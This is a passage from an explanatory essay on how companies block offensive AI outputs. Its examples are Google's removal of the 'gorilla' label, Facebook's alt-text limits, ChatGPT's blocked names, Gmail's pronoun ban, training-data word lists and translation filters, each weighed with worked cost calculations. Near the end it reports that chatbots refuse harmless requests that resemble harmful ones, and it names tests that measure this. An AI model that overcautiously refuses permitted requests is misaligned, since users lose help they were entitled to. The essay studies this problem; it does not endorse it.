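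The loss of labels for other primates is better documented. Google's error in 2015 involved only the gorilla label, but by 2023 its users could no longer search for baboons or orangutans either. Blocking more labels prevents the same insult with another primate's name, but there is no obvious place to stop, and with each added word more people lose correct labels.

A block also hides whether the classifier has improved. While the label is switched off, users can't report mistakes, and journalists can't check whether newer models still make them. The New York Times wrote that Google had worked on the technology but "never allowed users to judge those efforts". In 2023 Google Lens did not name a gorilla but offered pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. This suggests that the software recognised the animal, but it doesn't show how the software would label a dim photo of a Black woman.

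Google itself loses less information, because it can test the classifier privately. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in internal tests, Google's Nest security camera, which was meant to tell familiar visitors from strangers, had mistaken some Black people for animals. Google fixed the problem before any customer had the feature. So the block mainly withholds evidence from people outside the company, who have to take Google's word that the technology is better.

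On learning in 2023 that the gorilla label was still missing, Alciné said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." Ordóñez asked how people could trust the software for other purposes if companies didn't solve such problems. A lasting block plausibly reduces trust, but these are two people's opinions, and neither the newspaper nor Wired surveyed users. Labeling another person a gorilla would presumably have reduced trust much more.

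### What blind users lose

A sighted person whose search fails can scroll through the photos and find the gorilla. A blind person relies on a screen reader, a program that reads the text on a page aloud, and can learn what a photo shows only if a person or a program has written a description of it, called alt text.

In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), Hanley, Barocas and colleagues examined how Facebook decided what its automatic alt text may mention. They worked from the company's public statements and did not test the system. Facebook began with the 200 concepts that human annotators most often picked out in a sample of users' photos, then removed 103, leaving 97. The removed concepts included words for gender, vague adjectives such as "young" and "happy", and some that were hard for a program to learn, such as "landmark".

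Facebook's system for describing friends' photos to blind people mentioned a concept only if it was at least about 80 percent confident, and it required up to 98 percent for a few sensitive concepts. Facebook's researchers cited the Google gorilla error among their reasons for these high thresholds, which meant that blind users were told less about the photos.

The descriptions often lacked detail. The artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through the system, and it described President Kennedy's drive through Dallas just before his assassination as "Ten people, car." Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". Hanley and colleagues attribute part of this to the technology of the time, so blocking does not explain all of it. In 2021 Facebook announced an increase to 1,200 concepts but did not mention any change to its rules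 for sensitive ones.

Facebook had a serious argument for leaving things out of its photo descriptions. A blind user can't check a description against the photo, and might repeat an insulting mistake in a comment to the person pictured. The project's leader said in some cases "no data is better than bad data". The company also tried reporting its confidence in each tag, but users found this cumbersome and hard to interpret.

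Museums tend to take the opposite view. Guidelines from the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York say that, as a general rule, whatever a sighted visitor can see should be shared with visitors who can't. But museums have people to write their descriptions and far fewer pictures to describe. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago had about 2,500 pieces in its collection, while Facebook users uploaded 350 million images a day.

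For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) asked 25 blind screen reader users what they wanted from descriptions of people in photos. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so belonged to groups that software often misdescribes. They wanted more detail about people's appearance than descriptions usually included, and several argued that they should have whatever information a sighted person has. But 19 knew of times when others had misrepresented their own race or gender, and 13 said this had significantly hurt them. They wanted careful descriptions, and several worried that mentioning race or gender every time would give it too much emphasis.

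These interviews were about words used to describe people, and neither Bennett and colleagues nor Hanley and colleagues measured what blind users lose when an app can't use the label "gorilla". The general argument still applies, and it affects both sides of the expected-cost rule. A correct label is worth more to somebody who can't otherwise tell what a photo shows, so $b$ is higher. A wrong label can also do more damage because the user can't spot it, so $C$ is higher too. The case for a block becomes weaker only if $b$ rises by a larger factor than $C$, and there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it does.

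### Insults that the block leaves in place

Blocking ape labels has no effect on other demeaning labels. In April 2025, William Damien wrote in PetaPixel that he had searched Apple Photos for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late dog, and the search brought up a portrait of his grandmother. Two years earlier, the same app had returned almost no primates for any search, but its "dog" label worked and produced the same kind of insult.

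The mistake affected one of several pictures of her in the library. Damien had no way to mark the result as wrong, so the portrait would come up every time he searched for "dog" unless he deleted it. One man's report can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that such an error could still reach a user ten years after Google's, in an app whose maker had apparently already blocked apes.

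Damien asked Apple for a button to remove a false result and for the option to send the picture to Apple as training material. He didn't ask Apple to block the word "dog", which would have taken away a search he often used.

The expected-cost rule also favors keeping the "dog" label, because dog photos are so common. If one upload in 50 shows a dog, a service of Google's size receives about 29 billion dog photos a year. If an insult is a million times worse than a missing label, the benefit of the label would outweigh the harm of up to about 29,000 insults a year. For "gorilla" the limit was between one and two. An insult counts the same in both calculations, but people have more pictures of dogs. A company that follows the rule will therefore remove rare labels and tolerate thousands of insults from popular ones. This may be the best overall trade, but it does not guarantee that the classifier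 will never insult anyone.

### Removing a label can erase a group

An app that can't find gorillas doesn't harm any group of people. But many other labels that engineers might want to block refer to people or to things people value, and blocking those can cause one harm while preventing another.

Katzman and colleagues describe a conflict between the remedies for two of their four types of harm, demeaning a group and erasing it. If a tagger might demean a group by misapplying a label connected with its identity, the simplest remedy is to remove the label. But the simplest remedy for erasure is to make sure that such labels exist and work, so an engineer can't do both. Suppose a tagger sometimes puts "Torah" on pictures of wrapping paper. Deleting the label would end the mistake, but if "Bible" stayed on the list, the app would label the scripture of one religion and not that of another.

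Labels for groups themselves raise the same problem. Hanley and colleagues report that in 2020 Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from returning "man" and "woman" and had it return words such as "person" instead, on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal gender. This avoids misgendering people and treating gender as something visible. But a photo of women marching for the vote can then be labelled "people", "walking" and "street", which Katzman and colleagues give as an example of a description that leaves out the point of the picture.

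Wired's 2018 test included searches that may show the same effect. The magazine uploaded more than 10,000 pictures used in face-recognition research. "African american" returned only an image of a grazing antelope. "Black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of men and women of any race. Google might have deliberately removed labels for race, or might never have trained any. Either way, users couldn't search for Black people by race, and the software matched their words to an animal's habitat or a style of photography instead.

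Blocking whole pictures can also erase people. Katzman and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content and also removed posts from queer communities. A filter meant to remove demeaning pictures had treated some groups' ordinary posts as obscene.

Katzman and colleagues argue from values and examples that this conflict exists, but they don't estimate how much harm removing or keeping labels causes. They suggest that a tagger's purpose can at least partly determine which to choose. Social media developers might remove labels to avoid demeaning people, while developers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasing a group is worse than an occasional wrong label. Facebook's alt text is a tool for blind users on a social media platform, so this advice could support either choice.

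## Narrower remedies than a block

A full block removes every correct "gorilla" label to prevent a few offensive ones. Engineers could instead require a higher score for that label, check for people first, use a vaguer word, or train a better classifier. Each of these keeps some correct labels but leaves some risk of an offensive one.

### A higher threshold for one label

Google raised the threshold for the label "gun" in April 2020. Kayser-Bril reported in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that Cloud Vision had labelled a hand-held thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned person's hand and "electronic device" in a light-skinned person's. In a second test, a salmon-coloured overlay on a dark-skinned hand changed the label from "gun" to "monocular". Google answered that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and that it had "adjusted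 the confidence scores". Within three days the picture no longer got the label, which shows that the fix worked on one picture. Google didn't say in its statement how many real guns lost their label.

To choose a threshold, engineers need to know how reliable the classifier's scores are. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 99 percent of the photos scoring 0.99 for "gorilla" would show a gorilla, but the other 1 percent could all be photos of Black people.

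Calibration also depends on the mix of photos. Suppose a test collection is half gorillas and half people, and at the chosen threshold the app applies the label "gorilla" to half of the gorillas and one person in 100,000. Then 99.998 percent of the "gorilla" labels are correct. But if a photo service holds 500,000 photos of people for every gorilla, as in the earlier estimate, the same threshold gives ten wrong labels for every correct one, so about 9 percent are correct.

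Engineers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold directly from photos of people. They collect $n$ random ones and put the threshold just above the highest "gorilla" score among them. A new photo from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$, so

$$\Pr[\text{new photo of a person gets the label}] \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This needs no assumption about the network. With 999,999 photos, the limit is one in a million. But this limit is an average over possible draws of the photos, and it can fail when the source changes.

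How many correct labels a higher threshold removes depends on how far apart the classifier scores photos of gorillas and photos of people. Suppose its totals for real gorillas follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier then labels 79 percent of gorilla photos at a threshold of 0.8, 51 percent at 0.95, and 21 percent at 0.99. If just one of the million photos of people has a total of 7, the threshold has to go above 0.999 to keep the label off that photo. Only about 2 percent of gorilla photos then keep the label, which is nearly the same as blocking it entirely.

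A confidence threshold that works for one network may also fail for its successor. Hazirbas and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP gave harmful labels with more confidence than smaller versions did, but not consistently more often. BLIP-2 assigned much lower confidence to its harmful labels, so the same threshold would remove more of them.

### Blocking the label when a person may be present

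A conditional block uses a second score. In the version that a LessWrong commenter suggested, the app shows "gorilla" only if

$$s_{\text{gorilla}} \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{person}} \le u$$

where $u$ is very low. The app then provably never shows "gorilla" on a photo whose person score is above $u$. But the proof is about the score, and a photo can contain a person whom the software fails to detect.

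Let $A$ be the event that a photo of a person scores as an ape, and $M$ the event that the person detector misses them. The rate of insults is

$$\Pr[A] \cdot \Pr[M \mid A]$$

The second factor is the detector's miss rate on the photos that score as apes, which may be very different from its average miss rate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 photos of people scores as an ape and the detector misses 1 person in 100. If the two errors are independent, both happen on one photo in a million. If dark or obscured faces cause both errors, the detector might miss 60 percent of the photos that score as apes, and the rate is then about 1 in 17,000. For a service that receives 730 billion photos of people a year:

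| Situation | Insult rate | Insults a year |
|---|---|---|
| No check for people | 1 in 10,000 | 73 million |
| Check with independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 730,000 |
| Check with a shared cause | 1 in 17,000 | 44 million |

Testing the two programs separately can't distinguish the last two rows. Suppose 1 percent of photos are dark and every ape error occurs on a dark photo. If the detector misses 60 percent of the dark photos and 0.4 percent of the others, its overall miss rate is still 1 percent.

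#### Evidence for a shared cause

Zunger's 2015 remarks about obscured faces, skin tones and lighting suggest that such a cause existed. Kotenko, in *Google Photos bug tags black people with racist term*, quotes him blaming "similar reasons" for the earlier "dog" labels on people. A dim or half-hidden face is also hard for a detector to find.

The newest study of detection by ethnicity, *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), supports this for faces. The researchers trained face detectors on photos that one annotator had sorted by perceived ethnicity. Two of the detectors were trained on data that included Black faces but left out another group. They missed about 14 percent of Black faces and between 8 and 11 percent of Asian, Indian and White ones. The researchers had removed the blurriest, smallest and most hidden faces and balanced the difficulty of the test photos across groups,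 so worse photos probably don't fully explain the gap.

Results for whole bodies are less consistent. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested models on 10,318 photos of 1,981 people who had consented to this use. Person detectors did better on darker skin in these photos but better on lighter skin in FACET, an older collection. One detector's accuracy depended on how many body points, such as elbows and knees, were visible. When many were visible, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone. They concluded that hidden body parts probably caused most of the gap.

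Darkness has a larger and more regular effect. In tests on FACET, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that a detector's performance fell for every skin tone as the researchers darkened the pictures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on street scenes:

| | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 27.3% | 27.2% |
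| Night | 47.2% | 44.0% |

The averages combine designs with very different miss rates. At night, the four general object detectors missed between 3 and 13 percent of people, while the four built for pedestrians missed between 73 and 92 percent. The 60 percent in the worked example is invented, but a company could easily do worse with one of the pedestrian detectors.

Hazirbas and colleagues report that face masks, glasses and beards considerably reduced the rate of harmful labels, which doesn't fit Zunger's explanation. They suggest that the models rely on the mouth and nose when they make the error. If so, covering a person's face makes them harder to detect but less likely to be labelled an ape, which would help a conditional block. However, ImageNet also has labels for masks and sunglasses, and these may simply push monkey labels out of the top five.

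So darkness is the best-supported shared cause, and covered faces are a doubtful one. None of these studies ran an ape classifier and a person detector on the same photos, which is necessary to measure $\Pr[M \mid A]$. A photo company could do this with fairly little effort, using about 300 independent photos of people that its classifier had mistaken for apes. If the detector found a person in all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate on such photos below 1 percent. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting them would take about three million photos of people, but staff would only have to inspect the ones labelled as apes.

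#### A conditional block in use

Google's *SpeciesNet*, the program behind Wildlife Insights, uses a conditional block. It combines a species classifier with a detector for animals, people and vehicles. If the detector is highly confident that it has found a person, the program outputs "human" whatever the classifier predicts. If the detector is less confident, the program still outputs "human" when that label is among the classifier's top five predictions with a reasonable score.

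SpeciesNet's rule is weaker than the LessWrong commenter's, which allows an animal label only when there is evidence that nobody is in the image. SpeciesNet gives the label unless it finds evidence of a person, so a person whom both parts miss can still be labelled as an animal.

The stricter rule hides more correct labels. Gorillas look somewhat like people, so a detector may give many of them a middling person score, and lowering $u$ hides the labels on more of those photos. If the detector works, the rule also hides the label on any photo of a child in front of the gorilla enclosure.

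### Falling back to a coarser label

A classifier that can't decide between "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" could answer "ape". Deng and colleagues worked out a way to do this in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), which *HD-CNN* (2014) describes as using ImageNet's hierarchy to trade accuracy against specificity. The labels form a tree, and the probability of a broad label is the sum of the probabilities below it. The program picks the label $v$ with the highest value of

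$$(r_v + \lambda)\,p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the label is right, $r_v$ measures how informative it is, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the program should be. Engineers raise $\lambda$ until accuracy on labelled photos reaches their target.

Suppose there are 1,024 exact labels, of which 256 are animals and 16 of those are primates. Measured in bits, "gorilla" is worth 10, "primate" 6, "animal" 2 and no label 0. If the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, the values are:

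| $\lambda$ | "Gorilla" | "Primate" | "Animal" | No label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0 | "Gorilla" |
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 5 | "Primate" |
| 30 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 30.4 | 30 | "Animal" |
| 50 | 30.0 | 44.8 | 49.4 | 50 | No label |

Falling back to a broader label works well for wildlife. Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that SpeciesNet names the species 83 percent of the time and that 94.5 percent of those names are correct. Otherwise, it can fall back to a genus, a family or just "animal". An insect classifier described in *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) falls back when its score is below 0.6. At the second level of its hierarchy, almost 6 percent of predictions didn't reach that score, and without the fallback those insects would have had no valid label.

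For photos of people, the coarser label can be just as offensive. "Animal" was one of the harmful labels in OpenAI's test of CLIP, and Goyal and colleagues also list it as harmful. Applying it to a Black woman still makes the old racist comparison, only less specifically.

The fallback label also depends on how the tree is arranged. WordNet puts "person" and "animal" on separate branches that meet at "organism", but a biological tree puts humans among the great apes. If a program using the biological tree can't choose between "human" and "gorilla" with enough confidence, it falls back to "great ape", which is accurate for any person but still insulting. Engineers can forbid such labels as fallbacks, but then the program gives no label when it can't tell whether a photo shows a person or an ape. And if the network is confident in a wrong label, it gives that label without falling back.

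Newer methods attach a guarantee to the fallback. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tests a program that outputs its best guess, the broader group containing that guess, or nothing informative. An exact label from the wrong group counts as a loss of 1. The wrong group, or the wrong member of the right group, counts as one half. In its basic form, conformal risk control uses $n$ labelled photos to choose a level of caution at which

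$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on those photos and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new photo from the same source is then at most $\alpha$.

This scoring penalizes calling a woman an animal no more than calling a wolf a dog. Engineers could set the loss for an insult at a million, but $B$ would then be a million too. They would need about a million labelled photos to keep the expected loss below 1, even if the classifier incurred no loss on any of them.

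### More and better balanced training data

Better training data can reduce offensive labels without blocking any correct ones. Goyal and colleagues compared the labels that networks gave to photos of people after being trained in the same way on 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion random Instagram pictures. The network trained on 1 billion pictures gave fewer harmful labels and more correct human ones than the network trained on 1 million. The improvement was clearer on face photos than on everyday scenes, where it was modest.

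Training on more pictures wasn't the only way to reduce harmful labels. A network trained by a similar method on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures, gave no more harmful labels than the best Instagram network. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the content of the training data may matter more than its scale. This fits Birhane and colleagues' finding that some models predicted "criminal" more often when trained on a larger collection of web pictures.

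Moussi and colleagues came closer to testing balance by removing one ethnic group at a time from the training photos while keeping the total number of photos the same. The detector missed 16.5 percent of Black faces when trained without any, compared with about 14 percent when another group was missing, so including Black faces helped by only two or three percentage points. By contrast, a detector trained without any Asian faces missed only 8 percent of Asian faces.

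The gap therefore can't come only from who is in the training photos. But Moussi and colleagues never trained on equal numbers from each group, about 71 percent of the annotated collection was White, and they measured missed faces rather than ape labels. The experiment still gives some support to Zunger's side of the dispute over the 2015 error, because adding a group's photos narrowed the gap without closing it.

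Good data is also expensive if the people in it consent and get paid. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 on 28,703 photos, or $10.75 each, and kept 10,318 of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. At $10.75 each, the 5,000 photos that Google used per label in 2013 would cost about $54,000, which is trivial for Google, but all 10 million photos for its 2,000 labels would cost about $108 million.

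Xiang and colleagues also warn against always responding to a gap in accuracy between groups by collecting more pictures of the group concerned, because this can add to the surveillance some groups already face. They traced one gap in face-matching accuracy between women and men to women's more varied hairstyles, and suggested making the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead. For the gorilla error, the equivalent might be to train on many more pictures of people from all groups in dim light or partly hidden from view.

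None of this guarantees that a classifier will never make an offensive prediction. Training reduces errors on the kinds of photo that engineers collected, but not necessarily on kinds they didn't foresee. If retraining cut the ape error from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the service in the example would still make that error 7.3 million times a year. *DINOv2* reports no animal labels on its 2,955 test faces, but acknowledges that a more thorough evaluation may reveal flaws.

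### Comparison with a full block

| Remedy | Remaining risk | Lost function |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | People whose photos score very high for "gorilla" | Gorilla photos with lower scores |
| Conditional block | People whom the detector misses | Gorillas beside people, and gorillas that the detector takes for people |
| Coarser label | "Ape" or "animal" on a person, and confident errors | The exact name of the animal |
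| Better training data | The same error, less often | None |
| Full block | None from the blocked words | Every correct use of those words |

The full block is the only remedy that eliminates the risk from a listed word, but it is also the only one that loses every correct use of that word. The other four remedies work better together than alone. Suppose better data and a higher threshold reduce the rate of labeling people as apes to one in a million photos of people, or 730,000 errors a year. Adding a conditional block whose detector misses 1 percent of those photos would leave 7,300 errors a year. If the detector misses 60 percent, 438,000 would remain.

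Under the expected-cost rule, the "gorilla" label stops being worthwhile at 14,600 insults a year if an insult is 100 times as bad as a missing label, and at 146 if it is 10,000 times as bad. The combination with the better detector is therefore worthwhile at the first ratio but not the second, and the one with the worse detector is worthwhile at neither. Both limits would be lower if the app failed to label some gorillas. For a company that considers an insult at least 10,000 times as bad as a missing label, the full block remains the better choice until the combined error rate on photos of people is below about one in 5 billion.

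## Blocked outputs in other products and in systems that write text

Other companies have dealt with offensive outputs much as Google did, by switching something off. This works best when a product has few possible outputs, and less well for systems that write free text, because they can word the same insult in many different ways.

### Facebook's "primates" prompt

In September 2021, Facebook users who had watched a Daily Mail video of an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men got an automated prompt asking if they wanted to "keep seeing videos about primates". The Daily Mail had uploaded the video on June 27, 2020, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Scroll.in's *Facebook apologises for feature labelling black men as ‘primates’ in a video* reproduces the tweet that exposed the prompt, in which Darci Groves asked friends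 at Facebook to escalate it.

Facebook apologised the next day. It called the prompt a "clearly unacceptable error" and took the recommendation software offline, according to Inquirer's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'* (2021). This switched off every topic recommendation, including the harmless ones, whereas Google had removed only one label from its tagger. The loss was probably small, since nobody had asked for the prompts.

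Scroll.in pointed out that humans are primates, so the label was insulting but literally true. Google's error had already made the team behind Facebook's photo descriptions more cautious, but that caution evidently didn't extend to the video feature.

### Pronouns in Gmail

In May 2018 Google launched Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. It might complete "I love" with "you" or "it", but never with "him" or "her". *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (Dave, 2018) reported that Google had blocked these pronouns because the tool might get somebody's gender wrong and offend users. A Google research scientist had found the problem that January, when the tool suggested "him" for a person whose gender he hadn't given. Google told Mashable that the block was already in place at launch (*Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns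 because humans are sexist*).

Gendered pronouns are unusually easy to block. English has only a handful, so engineers can list them all, and the proof that the tool never suggests them is as simple as the one for "gorilla". Users also lose little, because they can easily type a word as short as "her" themselves.

The block removes correct suggestions. After "My sister arrives at noon and I'll meet", the word "her" is almost certainly right. Google could have allowed pronouns when the email had already made the person's gender clear, but that would have required another program to decide when it was clear. The guarantee covers only pronouns, so a tool that suggested "Mr" before a stranger's surname could still get the person's gender wrong unless engineers blocked that too.

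### Names that ChatGPT would not write

Around the start of December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". When asked who he was, it began an answer, deleted the text partway through and displayed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A 404 Media reporter got the same error by asking about the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*).

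The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed three more blocked names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that many of the six names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. In 2023 the chatbot made lurid false claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, who settled with OpenAI out of court.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information to protect people's privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it fixed the error. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names were still blocked. OpenAI declined to comment on individual cases, so the link between the complaints and the blocks is inferred from who was on the list, though the inference is strong for Hood.

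A block on a name suppresses true statements about the person along with false ones, and it affects everyone who shares the name. One news report on the blocked names gave the example of a teacher who couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a student called David Mayer. Nobody appears to have measured how many people the blocks affected.

The protection was also partial. Willison noted that the blocks did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT app and the underlying model could still produce the names and perhaps the false claims. Even in the app, a user could have asked about the mayor of Hood's town without naming him. Someone worried about defamation still benefits from a guarantee that his name never appears, because it prevents the most direct form of the accusation.

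### Why a block on free text becomes a filter

Google's 2013 tagger had 1,100 labels, and engineers could delete any of them. A language model instead builds its answer from word-pieces, choosing them one at a time from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An answer of 100 pieces can take

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

forms, so nobody can go through the possible answers beforehand and strike out the offensive ones. The company has to check each answer as the model writes it.

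The simplest check is a list of banned words, but "She belongs in a zoo" contains no word that anyone would ban. It is harmless as an answer about a lost penguin and demeaning as a caption for a photo of a Black woman. The offensive pairing now consists of a request $x$ and an answer $y$, and a filter has to judge the two together:

$$\text{show } y \text{ only if } c(x,y) < t$$

Here $c$ is a trained program's score for how harmful $y$ is as an answer to $x$, and $t$ is a threshold. The filter is therefore itself a classifier, and it too will receive inputs that nobody foresaw. To guarantee that the model never insults anyone, one would have to guarantee that the filter never misses an insult. Even in principle, a filter can't catch everything if it lets through text in a code that the user can decode and the filter can't.

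A filter that rarely blocks a harmless answer can still block more harmless answers than harmful ones, because harmless answers are so much more common. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking one harmless answer in 1,000. Each day the filter stops 99,000 harmful answers and lets 1,000 through. It also blocks about a million harmless answers, roughly ten for every harmful one it stops. A stricter filter would let fewer harmful answers through but would usually block more harmless ones.

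Engineers have filtered the text used to train models, the words models generate and the requests users send. Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks of each kind of filter.

### Words removed from training text

C4 is a large collection of English web pages that engineers use to train language models. Its makers removed every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, such as "porn" and "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where losing a word does little harm.

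In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had excluded and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear in removed documents than words for race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample, 22 percent of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the documents in that sample were what the list was meant to remove, but it also removed much ordinary writing about gay people.

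Dodge and colleagues then used a program trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each document's variety of English:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The labels describe the language of a page. Dodge and colleagues did not try to determine who wrote it. A program trained on tweets may also mislabel longer web pages, but a gap between 42 and 6 percent is too large to dismiss as noise. One likely reason is that the list treats a word the same way no matter who writes it. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a racial slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, which causes less offence when they use it.

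The list worsened the shortage of African American English in C4, but most of the shortage came from the web pages collected or from how the program classified them. After filtering, 0.07 percent of documents were in African American English and 97.8 percent were White-aligned. The removal rates imply that African American English made up only about 0.11 percent before filtering.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build such collections. They expect models trained on the remaining text to work worse for the people whose writing is missing, but they didn't train models to test this. They also note that the list doesn't achieve its purpose, since people can write hateful text without using any word on it.

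### Steering a model away from toxic text

Engineers can also leave the training text alone and change what the finished model writes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model:

- training the model further on non-toxic comments
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it writes
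- combining its word probabilities with those of a second model
- generating ten answers and keeping the one that a classifier scores as least toxic

They measured part of the cost as perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If the model gave the word-pieces that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

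A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in 50 has a perplexity of 50. Higher is worse.

A good method should raise perplexity, which measures how hard text is for the model to predict, only on toxic text. The methods raised GPT-2's perplexity a lot on toxic tweets, but they also raised it on harmless tweets, and by unequal amounts. Adjusting the model's internal numbers multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

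The gap widened as the suppression became stronger. Before any suppression, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With the second-model method at a high setting, it was nearly 400 times as high. The tweets came in pairs, with the same content in each variety, so differences in subject don't explain this. That setting is extreme, though. Xu and colleagues used a weak version of the method in their main comparison because the default made perplexity almost infinite.

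They also had crowdworkers compare the altered models' writing with the original's, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. All four methods produced less toxic text. But workers rated the second-model method worse at staying on topic in more than 80 percent of their judgements, and they preferred it on that measure only half as often for prompts in African American English as for prompts in White-aligned English. The exact ratios are uncertain with so few prompts, but quality was lower for African American English on every measure.

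Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the comments that all four methods use to learn what is toxic. The people who labelled those comments were often unfamiliar with African American English and mistook harmless phrases for abuse. Many comments that mention minorities are attacks on them, so a program learns to associate the mention itself with toxicity. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, showed the same pattern.

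GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so its figures don't apply to them. But the same cause affects any filter trained on labels that people assigned unevenly.

### Banning words in translation

Machine translation allows a cleaner measurement, because the original sentence shows what the output should mean. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) states that a translator should render an insult in the source faithfully but never add one. Researchers call an insult that appears only in the translation "added toxicity".

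Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, built a conditional block for this, called MinTox:

1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. Check the translation against a list of toxic words for that language.
3. If it contains one, check the source sentence too.
4. If the source is clean, translate again with the detected word banned.

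In text translation, averaged across many languages, MinTox cut the share of sentences with a toxic word from 0.592 to 0.033 percent, a 94 percent reduction. BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, fell from 17.96 to 17.29. In translation from English speech to text in other languages, the share fell from 0.488 to 0.082 percent and BLEU fell only from 22.31 to 22.28. Meta then used MinTox in its *Seamless* (2023) speech translator.

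The condition in steps 2 to 4 limits the loss in translation quality, because the system translates nearly every sentence as before. In a test on speech translated from English into other languages, banning the whole list instead of the detected word cut the remaining toxicity from 0.176 to 0.080 percent, but it also lowered BLEU from 24.92 to 23.89.

An average over all sentences is also a poor measure of how the ban affects the few sentences it alters. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) reports separate results for ordinary text and for sentences with added insults, using a method that adjusts the network's internal numbers when it detects an added insult. The method reduced added toxicity by 57 percent across 164 languages and kept 99.5 percent of the BLEU score. But that score comes from ordinary text, in which the translator had added almost no real insults.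 For sentences where it had added them, tested in six languages, the new translations kept only about 95 percent of the original translations' similarity in meaning to the source.

That similarity fell, even though the old translations contained a mistaken insult, because removing a wrong word doesn't supply the right one. In one example, the system translated "dreadlocked grandfathers" into a vulgar Spanish phrase without the method, and into the Spanish for "daring grandfathers" with it. In another, the method reduced "shaggy veteran" to "veteran". MinTox had the same problem. When it banned a vulgar Catalan mistranslation of "hearing-impaired girl", the system produced a phrase about a herring.

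A banned word can still appear in the output. Native speakers checked the Catalan translations in which the original system had added an insult. MinTox reduced these from 231 to 21, and 18 of the 21 contained "porqueria", a word for filth. The software had banned the sequence "por", "quer", "ia", but the model usually generated the word as "por", "qu", "eria", which the ban didn't cover. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest banning every possible way of splitting a word.

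In Spanish, insults on the list fell from 826 to 59, but another 17 had changed into words not on the list. Sixteen of these were "burro" (donkey), used to mean stupid. The list also produced some false positives, including a few harmless uses of words for apes.

Many of the insults appeared because the system mistranslated rare words such as "stocky" or "yuppie". Costa-jussà and colleagues think that translating rare words better would reduce added toxicity without banning any words. That would be like improving the gorilla classifier while keeping its "gorilla" label.

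### Harmless requests that language models refuse

A chatbot can also decline a request to avoid giving a harmful answer, but many harmless questions resemble harmful ones, so it may decline those too. OR-Bench, a common test for this mistake, consists of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, along with some that are unsafe. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording.

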